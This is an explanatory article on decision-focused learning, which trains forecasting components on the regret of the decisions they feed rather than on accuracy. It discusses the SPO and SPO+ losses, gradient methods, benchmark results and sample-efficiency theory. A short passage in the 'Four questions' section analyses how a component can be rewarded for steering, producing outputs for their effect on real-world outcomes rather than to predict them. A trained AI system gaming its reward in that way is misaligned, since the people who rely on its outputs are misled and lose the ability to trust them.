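# Training AI Components on Downstream Decision Loss Instead of Local Accuracy

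## Local accuracy and decision loss

Many AI systems contain one part that estimates something and another that acts on the estimate. For example, a route planner forecasts travel times and then picks the fastest route, and an electricity company forecasts demand and then schedules generators. Engineers usually train the forecasting part to be accurate, but they can instead train it on how well the resulting decisions turn out, even if its forecasts become less accurate. Operations researchers often call this decision-focused learning, though Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, lists several other names, such as task-based learning and end-to-end learning.

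In *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, Bengio (1998; first published in a journal in 1997) trained a neural network to manage a portfolio of 35 Canadian stocks based on the profit from its trades instead of the error of its forecasts. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) took the idea beyond finance by working out how to pass a training signal back through the optimisation program that makes the decision.

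### From input to outcome

Here, a component is any trained part of a larger system whose output another part, or a person, uses to make a decision. The component turns an input, such as the weather and the time of day, into a prediction, such as the travel time on each road. The decision maker uses the prediction to choose an action, and the loss measures how bad the resulting outcome is.

A local loss compares the component's output with the quantity it should predict. Squared error is the most familiar example. A decision loss measures how well the decision based on that output turns out. It is usually regret, the difference in objective value between the decision taken and the best decision available.

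Each loss has its own training method. In two-stage training, also called estimate-then-optimize, engineers fit the component to a local loss and then connect it to the decision maker. In decision-focused training, also called end-to-end or integrated training, they fit the component by minimising decision loss or a stand-in for it. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), compares the two procedures. Both make a prediction, measure a loss and adjust the component's parameters. Two-stage training measures the squared error of the prediction, while decision-focused training uses the prediction to solve the decision problem and then computes the regret under the true costs. This extra step takes a lot of computation, because the computer must solve an optimisation problem for every training example on every pass through the data.

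### Two routes

A small example, adapted from Liu's tutorial, shows how far the two losses can diverge. A driver can take either of two routes. The first always costs 1. The second actually costs 1.1, but the driver sees only the component's prediction of that cost and takes whichever route appears to cost less.

| Predicted cost of second route | Prediction error | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
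| 1.9 | 0.8 | First | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | First | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | Second | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | Second | 0.1 |

A prediction of 1.9 is badly wrong but harmless, because the driver still takes the first route. A prediction of 0.95 is much closer to the truth, but it sends the driver down the second route, which is worse (1.1 instead of 1). The driver's choice depends only on whether the prediction is above or below 1. Squared error measures only the distance from the true value, so training a component on it may mostly correct the harmless 1.9 and barely penalize the harmful 0.95.

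Bengio found the same problem in real data. As a network trained on squared error, its forecasts steadily improved, but the profits from trading on them rose and fell. Over a six-year test period, the network trained on forecasts earned an average of 9.7% a year and the one trained on profit earned 14.2%, compared with 6.8% for buying and holding all the stocks. The training objective may not explain the whole difference, because the profit-trained network also had a trading module with adjustable parameters, while the other used fixed trading rules that Bengio had tuned by hand.

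The table also shows why decision loss is awkward to train on. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which uses the slope of the loss to find small parameter changes that reduce it. But moving the prediction from 0.95 to 0.96 leaves the regret at exactly 0.1, and it stays there until the prediction crosses 1, where it drops immediately to zero. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for changing the parameters.

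Researchers get around this by minimising a surrogate loss, an easier substitute for the loss that matters. Several surrogates exist for problems like this one, where the regret is called SPO loss. Researchers can also mix some of the local loss back in. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) measured the curvature of both losses and found that decision loss was extremely flat and that a weighted blend of the two recovered some of the prediction loss's curvature.

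### When an accurate prediction is enough

If a component predicted every cost perfectly, the decision maker would always choose correctly, and decision-focused training would be pointless. Real predictions can't be perfect, because costs vary in ways that can't be predicted from any input. For a large class of problems, though, a weaker condition than perfect prediction is enough to make decision-focused training unnecessary.

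Suppose the second route costs 0.6 on half of all days and 1.6 on the other half, and nothing the driver can observe distinguishes the two kinds of day. Its average cost is 1.1, so the driver does best to take the first route every day. The driver needs to know only the average. The same holds whenever the total cost is linear in the uncertain quantities, meaning that it is a sum of unknown costs, each multiplied by an amount that the decision fixes. Write *c* for the list of road costs, *w* for the list of roads used and *x* for the input. The expected cost of a trip is then

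E[*c*·*w* | *x*] = E[*c* | *x*]·*w*

and the right-hand side contains nothing about the costs except their mean given the input. That mean is also what minimises squared error. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, two-stage training therefore arrives at the best possible decisions, and decision-focused training cannot improve on them.

Even these best decisions have some regret when compared with the best choices in hindsight. On days when the second route costs 0.6, the driver could have saved 0.4, so the average regret over all days is 0.2. No component working from the same inputs can remove this regret. Some researchers therefore measure regret against the best policy, meaning the best rule for mapping inputs to actions, and the driver's regret on that measure is zero.

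So for linear costs, training on decision loss and training on local accuracy give different results only when data or model capacity is limited. The clearest case is a misspecified model, one that cannot exactly describe the process that produced the data. Liu gives the example of fitting a straight line to a route's cost when the true relationship is curved. With the line that has the smaller overall error, the driver switches routes when the input reaches about 4, although the right place to switch is near 1. A line that fits worse overall puts the switch in the right place. A straight line cannot match the curve everywhere, but training on decision loss makes it accurate where the best route changes.

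Donti and colleagues tested this with a simulated company that must order stock before it knows demand. When both the true demand process and the model were linear, ordinary statistical fitting gave the lowest costs. When the true process was nonlinear but the model was still linear, ordinary fitting did very poorly. Training on the company's costs did much better by finding a different linear model that suited those costs.

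Their test on more than eight years of real electricity data gave a similar result. To keep the calculations tractable, the researchers assumed a bell-shaped distribution of demand with constant spread, which they knew to be wrong. A shortage of power cost a hundred times as much as an equal surplus. The network trained on the cost of the schedules made less accurate forecasts than the one trained on squared error, but its schedules cost 38.6% less. Part of this gain came from weighting errors by their cost, since the improvement over a network trained on cost-weighted squared error was 8.6%. In a third test, on battery trading, the average gains were not statistically significant.

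Training for accuracy can also work better when data is limited. Regret reflects only the effect on the choice, so training on it discards most of the information in a recorded cost. Two-stage training can therefore learn faster from the same number of examples when the model family contains the true model.

### When the mean is the wrong target

Outside the linear case, even a perfect forecast of the mean can produce bad decisions. The standard example is the newsvendor, who must decide in the morning how many newspapers to buy without knowing how many people will want one. Suppose each paper costs the vendor 3, each customer who leaves without one costs 10 in lost sales, and leftover papers are worthless.

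Each additional paper costs 3 whether or not it sells, and saves 10 if it does, so it is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it is above 30%. The vendor should therefore stock the 70% quantile of demand, the level that demand exceeds on only 30% of days. In general, with a purchase cost *c* and a lost-sale cost *p*, the best order is the quantile at (*p* − *c*)/*p*.

If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the mean is 50 and the best order is 70. Ordering 50 costs the vendor an average of 275 a day, with 150 spent on papers and 125 lost in missed sales. Ordering 70 costs an average of 255, so the vendor loses 20 a day by ordering the mean, even when the forecast of the mean is exactly right.

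An engineer can correct this in two ways. If the engineer has worked out the formula, two-stage training can stay, with the component fitted to the 70% quantile instead of the mean. Otherwise the engineer can train on the vendor's costs directly. If the vendor orders whatever number the component produces, this training will move that number from 50 towards 70 without anyone deriving the formula. The first method is not always available. Liu describes newsvendor problems with several products in which no single demand forecast leads to the best order, so the decision maker needs the whole probability distribution.

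### Where the training signal comes from

"Training on decisions" can mean different things depending on where the outcomes come from. In the simplest case, engineers compute decision loss on recorded outcomes that the component cannot affect. For example, if a city has logged the travel time on every road for every past day, a program can calculate how long any route would have taken on any of those days. Changing the component's predictions changes which route the program scores, but not the logged times.

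Records are rarely that complete. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, point out that travel-time data often come from individual trips and give only the total time for the route taken. Travel times for the other routes then have to be estimated. This works only if past drivers varied their routes enough and their choices did not depend on unrecorded factors that also affected travel times. The log is still fixed, however, and the component being trained did not help produce it.

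*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose reward comes from outcomes after someone has acted on its output. At each step, the learner samples a set of predicted costs from a distribution, the solver picks the best decision for those predictions, and the learner sees only the real cost of that decision. One part of the training signal shifts probability towards predictions that led to low-cost decisions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A second part uses the accumulated outcomes to estimate the true costs, which makes learning less noisy.

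In that study, the learner's decisions do not affect the underlying costs, so taking a road does not make it slower. Often decisions do affect the outcome, as when a shop's price changes how many people buy. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) treats the case where a decision changes the distribution of the quantity the component predicts. A reward based on real outcomes then reflects both the accuracy of the component's output and the output's effect on the world.

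The last arrangement is repeated retraining on data that the component's own decisions helped to produce. Each round can look like ordinary two-stage training, with a local loss and a fixed dataset, but the previous version of the component influenced that dataset. If a navigation service forecasts a quiet road, drivers crowd onto it and the forecast is wrong. The next version, trained on that traffic, forecasts a busy road, so drivers stay away and the forecast is wrong again. In *Performative Prediction*, a review of predictions that change the outcomes they are about, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give conditions under which this process settles on a stable model. Roughly, changes in the model must affect the data only weakly compared with how sharply the loss penalises departures from the best fit. The stable model is the best fit to the data it generates, so those data give no reason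 to change it, even though a different model might do better once deployed.

Retraining can also preserve mistakes. If the component wrongly rates a road as slow and the planner never uses that road again, no new data will arrive to correct the error.

### Four questions

The first question about any component trained on decision loss is how much it improves on one trained with a well-chosen local loss. Comparing it with plain squared error can overstate the benefit, as the electricity example suggests. The second question is how stable the training is, since decision loss can have flat stretches and sudden jumps, and in some systems the data shift with every new version.

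Third, training on decision loss can change what a component's output means. A newsvendor's component may output 70 because that number suits the ordering decision, but a colleague who reads it as expected demand will be misled. Regret also doesn't determine the output's units. If a component predicts the cost of both routes, predictions of 10 and 11 lead to the same choice as 1 and 1.1, so their regret is the same.

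A component may also be rewarded for steering, which means producing an output for its effect on later decisions or data rather than for its accuracy. Training on recorded outcomes leaves little room for this. The component can shade its output so that the newsvendor places a better order, but it cannot change how many people wanted a paper. When the reward comes from outcomes in the world, an output that changes those outcomes can score as well as one that predicts them accurately. *Performative Power* (2022) makes the same distinction for companies. A firm can minimise its loss on existing data, but it can also reduce its loss after deployment by pushing people towards more convenient behaviour. Retraining is an intermediate case. A single round on fixed data does not reward steering, but an engineer who keeps whichever version scores best after deployment does.

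## Predicting travel costs for a route planner

Route planning is the standard test problem for decision-focused training. A component predicts the cost of each road, and a solver, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, finds the cheapest route under those predictions. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017), Elmachtoub and Grigas kept both steps and changed only how the component is trained. They named their decision loss the SPO loss, after the title's initials, and designed a surrogate for it, SPO+, which researchers still use as a baseline.

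### A loss made of flat steps

Write *c* for the true road costs and *ĉ* for the predicted ones. Let *w*(*ĉ*) be the route that the solver picks when it receives the costs *ĉ*, written as a list with a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road. Then

SPO loss = *c*·*w*(*ĉ*) − *c*·*w*(*c*)

This is the regret from the previous section: the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one.

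The definition needs a rule for ties. If a component predicts a cost of zero for every road, all routes tie, and this useless component would get a perfect score if the solver happened to pick the best route. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use the highest true cost among the tied routes.

A geometric picture shows why the SPO loss is hard to train on. The list of predicted costs is a point in a space with one dimension per road. Each route is the cheapest in one region of this space. The region is a cone with its tip at the origin, because doubling every cost never changes which route is cheapest. With two routes of one road each, the space is a plane, and the diagonal line where the two costs are equal separates the two cones. Elmachtoub and Grigas's test network has 25 junctions in a grid and 40 one-way roads, so its cost space has 40 dimensions. A trip between opposite corners can follow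 70 routes, so the space has 70 cones.

The SPO loss is constant inside a cone because the chosen route stays the same. It is zero in the cone that contains the true costs. In any other cone, it equals the extra true cost of that cone's route compared with the best route. When a prediction crosses from one cone to the next, the loss jumps by the difference in true cost between the two routes. The two-route example, with its flat stretches and sudden drop, was the simplest case.

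Averaging the loss over many days does not smooth its steps, because the boundaries between cones depend only on the road network and stay in the same place whatever the true costs are. Liu shows that the slope of the expected loss is therefore also zero almost everywhere. Minimising the loss without using its slope is hard too. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that a special case of minimising SPO loss is sorting examples into two classes with as few mistakes as possible, which is computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

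Liu shows that the SPO loss is at most the size of the prediction error multiplied by a constant that depends on the network, so very accurate forecasts still guarantee good routes.

### The SPO+ surrogate

SPO+ replaces the steps with a sloping surface. Its formula is easiest to read in this form:

SPO+ loss = (2*ĉ* − *c*)·*w*(*c*) − (2*ĉ* − *c*)·*w*(2*ĉ* − *c*)

The costs 2*ĉ* − *c* are what the predictions would be if every error were twice as large. For example, if a road's true cost is 1.1 and the component predicts 0.95, doubling the error gives 0.8. SPO+ takes the route that is cheapest under the true costs and measures how much more it costs than the cheapest route under these exaggerated costs. If it is still the cheapest, the loss is zero.

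In the two-route example from the previous section, the first route costs 1 and the second costs 1.1:

| Predicted cost of second route | SPO loss | Second route's cost with the error doubled | SPO+ loss | Slope of SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | −2 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.9 | −2 |

The slopes come from the subgradient, which is a substitute for the gradient on surfaces with kinks:

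2(*w*(*c*) − *w*(2*ĉ* − *c*))

For the prediction 0.95, the best route under the true costs is the first (1, 0), and the lowest-cost route under the exaggerated costs is the second (0, 1). The subgradient is therefore (2, −2). Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, lowering the predicted cost of the first route and raising that of the second. If the first route's cost is fixed at 1, a step size of 0.01 moves the second prediction from 0.95 to 0.97. Two more steps bring it to 1.01, and the driver now takes the right route. Training continues until the prediction reaches 1.05, which leaves a small safety margin. The harmless prediction of 1.9 does not change.

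Elmachtoub and Grigas derive SPO+ from the SPO loss in three steps. They first rewrite the SPO loss as a search over all routes for the one with the highest true cost, with a penalty for choosing a route whose predicted cost is above the minimum. If the penalty is large enough, only routes with the minimum predicted cost are worth choosing, and the result is exactly the SPO loss. They then fix the penalty rate at 2. Finally, they replace the minimum predicted cost with the predicted cost of the route whose true cost is lowest. Neither of the last two steps can lower the loss, so SPO+ is never smaller than the SPO loss.

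They also make the loss convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so training a linear component can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. When the task is to sort examples into two classes, SPO+ is the hinge loss, the standard training loss for a classifier called a support vector machine.

SPO+ is convex, but as a result it exaggerates the decision loss. Predictions of 0.95 and 0.1 send the driver down the same wrong road, with the same decision loss of 0.1, but SPO+ is 0.2 for the first and 1.9 for the second.

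### When SPO+ finds the best routes

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also reduces the loss that matters. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a model that can represent any relationship, the component that minimises SPO+ also minimises SPO loss. The proof mainly requires that, for any given input, the distribution of costs is continuous and symmetric about its mean.

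Under these conditions, training with SPO+ leads the model to predict the mean cost, as training with squared error does, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer SPO+. Its advantage must come from cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as misspecified models.

Symmetry matters in practice because delays are often lopsided. Suppose the second route costs 0.9 on 80% of days and 2.9 on the other 20%, and the driver can't tell in advance which kind of day it is. Its average cost is 1.3, so the driver should always take the first route, which costs 1. Minimizing squared error gives a prediction of 1.3, which leads to the right choice. The average SPO+ loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.95, which sends the driver down the second route every day. In this two-route problem, minimizing SPO+ loss selects the route that is better on most days, however large the losses on the remaining days.

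### The grid experiment

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on artificial data for their grid, with trips from the northwest to the southeast corner. Five inputs determine the cost of each road through a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The component is always a linear model, so it is more misspecified at higher degrees. They trained it on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples, either without noise or with each cost multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. They repeated every setting 50 times with new cost formulas and measured regret on 10,000 fresh examples.

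They compared SPO+ with linear models trained on squared error and on absolute error, which is less sensitive to extreme values. They also trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and can fit curved relationships.

At degrees 1 and 2, the linear models performed about equally well, though squared error did slightly better when the costs were noisy. SPO+ pulled ahead as the degree rose. With 1,000 examples at degrees 6 and 8, it clearly beat the random forests and absolute error, which both beat squared error. With 5,000 examples, the random forests caught up with SPO+. A more flexible component trained for accuracy could therefore match decision-focused training, but it needed more data.

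The gap between SPO+ and squared error also overstates the benefit of training on decisions. High-degree polynomials produce a few very large travel costs, which squared error weights heavily. Switching to absolute error narrowed the gap, even though absolute error doesn't take routes into account either.

In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) ran a very similar test with 1,000 training examples and no noise. They expressed regret as a percentage of the best routes' cost. At degree 2, squared error gave a regret of 0.14% and SPO+ gave 0.12%. At degree 8, the figures were 15.4% and 4.4%. When they added noise of up to 50% to the degree-8 costs, the figures rose to 20.7% and 10.5%, so the relative advantage of SPO+ shrank.

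SPO+ was slower to train. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiment, it took up to a second with 100 examples and 1 to 15 minutes with 5,000, while the other methods took a few seconds.

### Other ways to get a gradient

Engineers can also remove the steps by modifying the decision problem so that its solution changes gradually with the predicted costs. They can let the solver split the traffic between routes and add a penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared shares, which is lowest for an even split. With predicted costs of 1 and 0.95 and λ = 0.1, the smoothed solver sends a quarter of the traffic down the first route and three quarters down the second. Raising the 0.95 slightly shifts some traffic to the first route, so the loss has a slope. If λ is below 0.05, all the traffic takes the second route and the slope is zero again. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to produce a slope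 but small enough to keep the smoothed problem close to the real one.

Differentiable solvers calculate this slope from the conditions that the best solution satisfies. They work well when the decision is continuous, as in Donti and colleagues' electricity schedules. For routes and other yes-or-no choices, they have to treat the choices as fractions, and the fractional solution can be far from any that someone could carry out. They also need a general-purpose solver that factorises large matrices, so they cannot use fast specialised algorithms like Dijkstra's.

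Perturbation methods keep the original solver. Some add random noise to the predicted costs, so that the average route over many noisy copies changes smoothly as the predictions change. Black-box differentiation runs the solver again on altered costs and uses the change in the route as a gradient. These methods work with any solver, but they call it repeatedly and only approximate the true gradient. Benslimane and colleagues' learner samples the predicted costs from a distribution, which gives a gradient that is correct on average but can be noisy enough to destabilise training.

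Researchers can also learn the loss. Liu describes a method that uses the solver to calculate the decision loss of several predictions for each training example, then fits a convex function to the results. The component trains on this function, which has a usable slope everywhere. A later version predicts the function's shape from the input, so that data from one example can improve the fit for others. Most solver calls now happen while fitting the loss, but training can push the component toward predictions for which the fitted function is lower than the real loss.

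Lee and colleagues' method, PEAR (Projected Error As Regret-gradient), takes a shortcut through the smoothed problem. They prove that the gradient of regret is the prediction error with the parts that cannot affect the decision removed, then rescaled by the curvature of the objective. For a linear problem with the quadratic penalty, the gradient is

(1/λ)(*e* − *J*ᵀ*v*)

where *e* is the prediction error *ĉ* − *c*, *J* lists the constraints that currently limit the solution, and *v* solves *JJ*ᵀ*v* = *Je*.

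In the two-route example, the prediction 0.95 gives errors of 0 and −0.15. The only constraint in force is that the traffic shares add up to 1. Raising both predicted costs by the same amount doesn't change the shares, so PEAR subtracts the average error, −0.075, from each error. This leaves 0.075 and −0.075, which PEAR divides by λ. A gradient descent step then lowers the predicted cost of the first route and raises that of the second, as SPO+ does.

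The proof holds only if a small change in the predictions leaves the same constraints in force. If the smoothed solver sends all the traffic down one route, PEAR removes the whole error and the gradient is zero. Lee and colleagues also found that the gradient can be weak over large regions, so they add back some of the error that the formula removed. On linear problems, PEAR therefore includes some ordinary accuracy training. They scale the error they add back to the size of the gradient, so it cannot help where the gradient is exactly zero.

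The grid test compared PEAR with SPO+ and three other decision-focused methods: the Fenchel–Young loss, black-box differentiation and LAVA. The first two are perturbation methods, and LAVA compares the best route with neighbouring solutions that it computes in advance.

| Training method | Regret, degree 2 | Regret, degree 4 | Regret, degree 8 | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 1.97% | 15.43% | 6–9 |
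| SPO+ | 0.12% | 0.76% | 4.40% | 42–49 |
| Fenchel–Young | 0.18% | 0.95% | 5.24% | 48–75 |
| Black-box differentiation | 0.51% | 2.13% | 14.83% | 85–139 |
| LAVA | 0.10% | 0.85% | 6.19% | 38–45 |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.77% | 4.25% | 24–38 |

PEAR and SPO+ are too close to rank here, because each method's results varied by more than a percentage point between runs at degree 8. PEAR's clearer advantage on this problem is speed. It did better on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a capacity. With 10% noise at degree 8, its regret on that problem was 0.49%, compared with 0.81% for SPO+ and 2.33% for squared error.

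Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on investment portfolios of large US companies, a problem with continuous decisions to which differentiable solvers apply directly. Training took 33 seconds with squared error, 122 with PEAR, and 148 and 322 with two differentiable solvers. The decision-focused methods had slightly lower average regret than squared error, but every method's regret was above 85% and the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

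### A benchmark of eleven methods

A method can do well on one decision problem and badly on another. In their survey, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues tested ten decision-focused methods and an accuracy-trained baseline on seven problems. Four of the methods are SPO+, Fenchel–Young, black-box differentiation and I-MLE, another perturbation method. Two more, QPTL and HSD, use smoothed solvers. The other four compare solutions stored in a cache. Three of these train the component to rank the solutions correctly, and the fourth, MAP, trains it to separate the best solution from the rest.

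| Problem | Lowest regret | Comparison with accuracy training |
|---|---|---|
| Grid routes | Accuracy training at degree 1, level with SPO+ at degree 2; I-MLE at degree 4; Fenchel–Young at degrees 6 and 8 | Most methods were better only at high degrees |
| Portfolios | MAP and the ranking methods at the highest degree | SPO+ was slightly better except at degree 1; I-MLE, Fenchel–Young, black-box differentiation and QPTL were worse |
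| Routes across video-game maps | A ranking method on most map sizes | Every method tested was much better |
| Scheduling jobs around electricity prices | SPO+, MAP, Fenchel–Young and I-MLE, close together | Two ranking methods were worse |
| Knapsack | QPTL at low capacity, black-box differentiation at higher capacities | SPO+ was better at every capacity |
| Matching related articles | I-MLE or QPTL in the first two versions | Most methods gained little in those versions |
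| Choosing the largest items in a list | QPTL and I-MLE, by a small margin | No accuracy-trained baseline |

The winning margins also varied. On the grid at degree 6, Fenchel–Young was barely ahead of SPO+, I-MLE and QPTL. On the matching problem, every method had a relative regret above 80%, so even the winners made poor decisions. Decision-focused training had its largest advantage on the video-game maps, where a neural network predicts the cost of crossing each square from a picture of the terrain. This advantage grew with the size of the map. A longer trip involves more choices, so the same prediction error is more likely to change at least one of them.

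Methods often failed because of how they get their gradients. QPTL performed poorly on the scheduling problem, where fractional schedules approximate real ones poorly, and well on the knapsack problem, where the fractional and whole-number solutions are similar. The perturbation methods did badly on the portfolio problem, perhaps because they were designed for linear limits and the portfolio problem has a curved limit on risk. SPO+ seldom performed best on a problem but was the most consistent across problems.

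SPO+ is also easier to set up, because only the learning rate needs tuning. The survey's search grid had 8 learning rates. I-MLE has three more settings, which bring the number of combinations to 576.

Training time depends mainly on how often a method calls the solver. On the scheduling problem, SPO+, I-MLE, Fenchel–Young and black-box differentiation took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data as accuracy training. The hardest schedules each took a tenth of a second to solve, about 100 times as long as a knapsack problem. The smoothed solvers were too slow to run on the video-game maps.

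Caching saves much of this time. The cached methods in the benchmark called the solver for only 5% of examples and otherwise picked the best solution found so far. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) timed SPO+ with and without a cache on a scheduling problem with ten jobs. Accuracy training took 36 seconds, SPO+ 1,103 and cached SPO+ 98. Both versions of SPO+ reduced the average regret in the worst 10% of cases by about 4% compared with accuracy training, so caching barely affected decision quality.

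### Outputs that are no longer costs

Regret does not determine the scale of the predicted costs, because multiplying them all by the same positive number moves the prediction along a ray from the origin and keeps it in the same cone. A planner could therefore choose excellent routes from these predictions but be unable to estimate arrival times.

The predicted costs may not even follow the pattern of the true costs. In an example similar to the straight-line one in the previous section, Elmachtoub and Grigas fit a separate line to each of two roads' costs. A pair of lines has zero SPO loss if they cross at an input between 0.8 and 0.9 and predict a lower cost for the correct road on each side of the crossing, even if both lines are far from the data.

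SPO+ only partly restores the unit of the predicted costs, because it penalises predictions that are too small but not ones that are too large. In the two-route example, where the real costs are 1 and 1.1, predicting 10 and 11 gives an SPO+ loss of zero, but predicting 0.1 and 0.11 gives a loss of 0.08. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding some squared error to the loss to avoid strange-looking predictions, and this would also pull the predictions back towards the real costs.

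The loss of meaning matters in practice when someone reuses the component for a different decision. Lee and colleagues trained components on the grid, then swapped the origin and destination without changing how the costs were generated. Regret rose sharply for the decision-focused components. It rose least for PEAR among them, but even less for the component trained on squared error. Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused components had memorised good paths instead of learning costs that apply to other trips.

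Training for accuracy does not always transfer better than training on decision loss. In a knapsack experiment, reducing the capacity from 0.5 to 0.3 hurt the component trained on squared error more than the decision-focused ones. The researchers suggest that the ranking of the items matters more in this problem than their exact values, and a ranking can remain useful at a different capacity.

### Rare large regrets

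A component with a low average regret can still occasionally make very bad decisions. Mandi, Berden and colleagues give an example in which one route always takes 30 minutes. Another takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, when a train blocks a railway crossing. Always taking the route with the crossing gives an average regret of 3 minutes, compared with 9 for the steady route. But an ambulance service might prefer the steady route because its regret is never more than 10 minutes, while the other route's regret is 30 minutes on the tenth day.

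To train for such cases, their method, RESTRO, minimises the average regret over the worst 10% of examples, a measure called conditional value at risk. For each small batch, it finds the SPO+ loss that only a tenth of the examples exceed. It then multiplies each example's gradient by a weight that is close to 1 if the example's loss is well above this threshold, one half if it is at the threshold and close to 0 if it is well below. The planner still receives one predicted cost per road and solves an ordinary shortest-path problem, so choosing a route takes no longer than before.

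They tested this on the grid after making some roads unreliable. Each day, these roads had an 80% chance of costing a tenth of their normal amount and a 20% chance of costing three times the normal amount, so their average cost was below normal. The table gives the average regret in the worst 10% of 1,000 test cases.

| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes, standard costs | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
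| Grid routes, some unreliable roads | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack, some unreliable items | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

With unreliable roads, SPO+ had about twice the tail regret of squared error. Mandi, Berden and colleagues attribute this to SPO+ giving every example equal weight, but squared error does the same. Another likely cause is that the costs of these roads are low on most days and very high on the rest, like the route that usually costs 0.9 and sometimes 2.9. This breaks the symmetry condition for SPO+, so it may favour these roads too strongly. RESTRO corrected the problem, but on the grid its advantage over squared error was smaller than the variation between runs. An engineer worried about rare delays could therefore get most of the improvement on the grid by returning to accuracy training.

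Minimising tail regret can also make the average trip longer, because regret compares each decision with the best choice in hindsight. In a second example, the alternative to the steady 30-minute route takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. The steady route has a regret of 25 minutes on the tenth day, while the alternative's regret is never more than 10 minutes. A planner that minimises tail regret therefore chooses the alternative, and the average trip takes 36.5 minutes instead of 30. A planner that minimised the worst travel times would choose the steady route.

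## When accuracy training gives lower regret

In the grid experiments, accuracy training roughly matched SPO+ when a linear model could describe the costs well and fell behind when it couldn't. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) gives a statistical explanation, proving that when the model family contains the true relationship, accuracy training can reach low regret with much less data than decision-focused training. The paper measures regret against the best policy, not the best choice in hindsight.

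### Learning where to switch

Their simplest example has one input and one parameter. The input *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and *Y* equals *x* plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ². The decision *z* can be any number from −1 to 1, and the loss is *Y*·*z*. The best policy chooses 1 when *x* is negative and switches to −1 when *x* passes zero.

The learner knows that the mean cost is a straight line with slope 1, but not where the line crosses zero. It therefore chooses among the lines *f*(*x*) = *x* − θ, which switch at θ. If it settles on θ = 0.2, it goes wrong only for inputs between 0 and 0.2, where it picks 1 instead of −1 and pays 2*x* too much. Averaging over all inputs gives

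regret = ∫₀^θ 2*x* · ½ d*x* = θ²/2

which is 0.02 in this case.

Two-stage training picks the θ with the smallest squared error, which is the average of *X* − *Y* over the *n* training examples. Each of these differences is pure noise with variance σ², so their average has variance σ²/*n*. The expected regret is therefore

E[θ²]/2 = σ²/(2*n*)

With σ = 1 and 100 examples, this is 0.005.

Decision-focused training picks the θ whose decisions would have had the lowest loss on the training examples. Its regret has no such simple formula, so Hu and colleagues simulated both methods 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On logarithmic scales, regret fell with a slope of −1.02 for two-stage training, or roughly as 1/*n*, and −0.67 for decision-focused training, or roughly as *n*^(−2/3). Cutting regret tenfold therefore takes about 10 times as much data with two-stage training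 and about 32 times as much with decision-focused training.

The gap comes from information that the decision loss doesn't use. Moving θ changes the recorded cost only when θ passes one of the observed inputs, so every θ between two neighbouring inputs gets the same score. An example at *x* = 0.9 doesn't help choose between θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, because both lead to the same decision there. In two-stage training, a cost recorded at 0.9 helps locate the crossing as much as one recorded at 0.01, because the slope of the line is known.

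Decision-focused training has to rely on examples near the switch, where the mean costs are close to zero and much smaller than the noise. A rough calculation gives the simulated slope. About *n*θ/2 examples lie between 0 and θ. Their mean costs add up to about *n*θ²/4, and the noise in their total is about σ√(*n*θ/2). The learner can reject a wrong θ only if the sum of the mean costs exceeds this noise, so θ must be at least some multiple of *n*^(−1/3). Regret is proportional to θ², so it shrinks as *n*^(−2/3).

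Without noise, two-stage training finds the exact line from a single example. Decision-focused training can still only place the switch somewhere between the closest inputs on either side of zero, and its regret falls as 1/*n*².

### Bounds that do not separate the methods

For linear costs in general, the simplest guarantee is Liu's bound from the previous section, which limits regret to a constant times the prediction error. The proof is short. With *c* for the true costs and *ĉ* for the predicted ones, the chosen route *w*(*ĉ*) is the cheapest under *ĉ*, so *ĉ*·(*w*(*ĉ*) − *w*(*c*)) is never positive, and subtracting it from the regret cannot make the result smaller:

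*c*·(*w*(*ĉ*) − *w*(*c*)) ≤ (*c* − *ĉ*)·(*w*(*ĉ*) − *w*(*c*)) ≤ *D*·‖*c* − *ĉ*‖

Here *D* is the largest distance between any two allowed decisions. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, prediction error usually shrinks as *n*^(−1/2), so the upper bound on regret does too.

This guarantee can be very loose. In the threshold example with σ = 1 and 100 examples, it allows an average regret of about 0.16, but the actual average is 0.005. The bound includes the prediction error at every input, but the error changes the decision only at the few inputs between 0 and θ.

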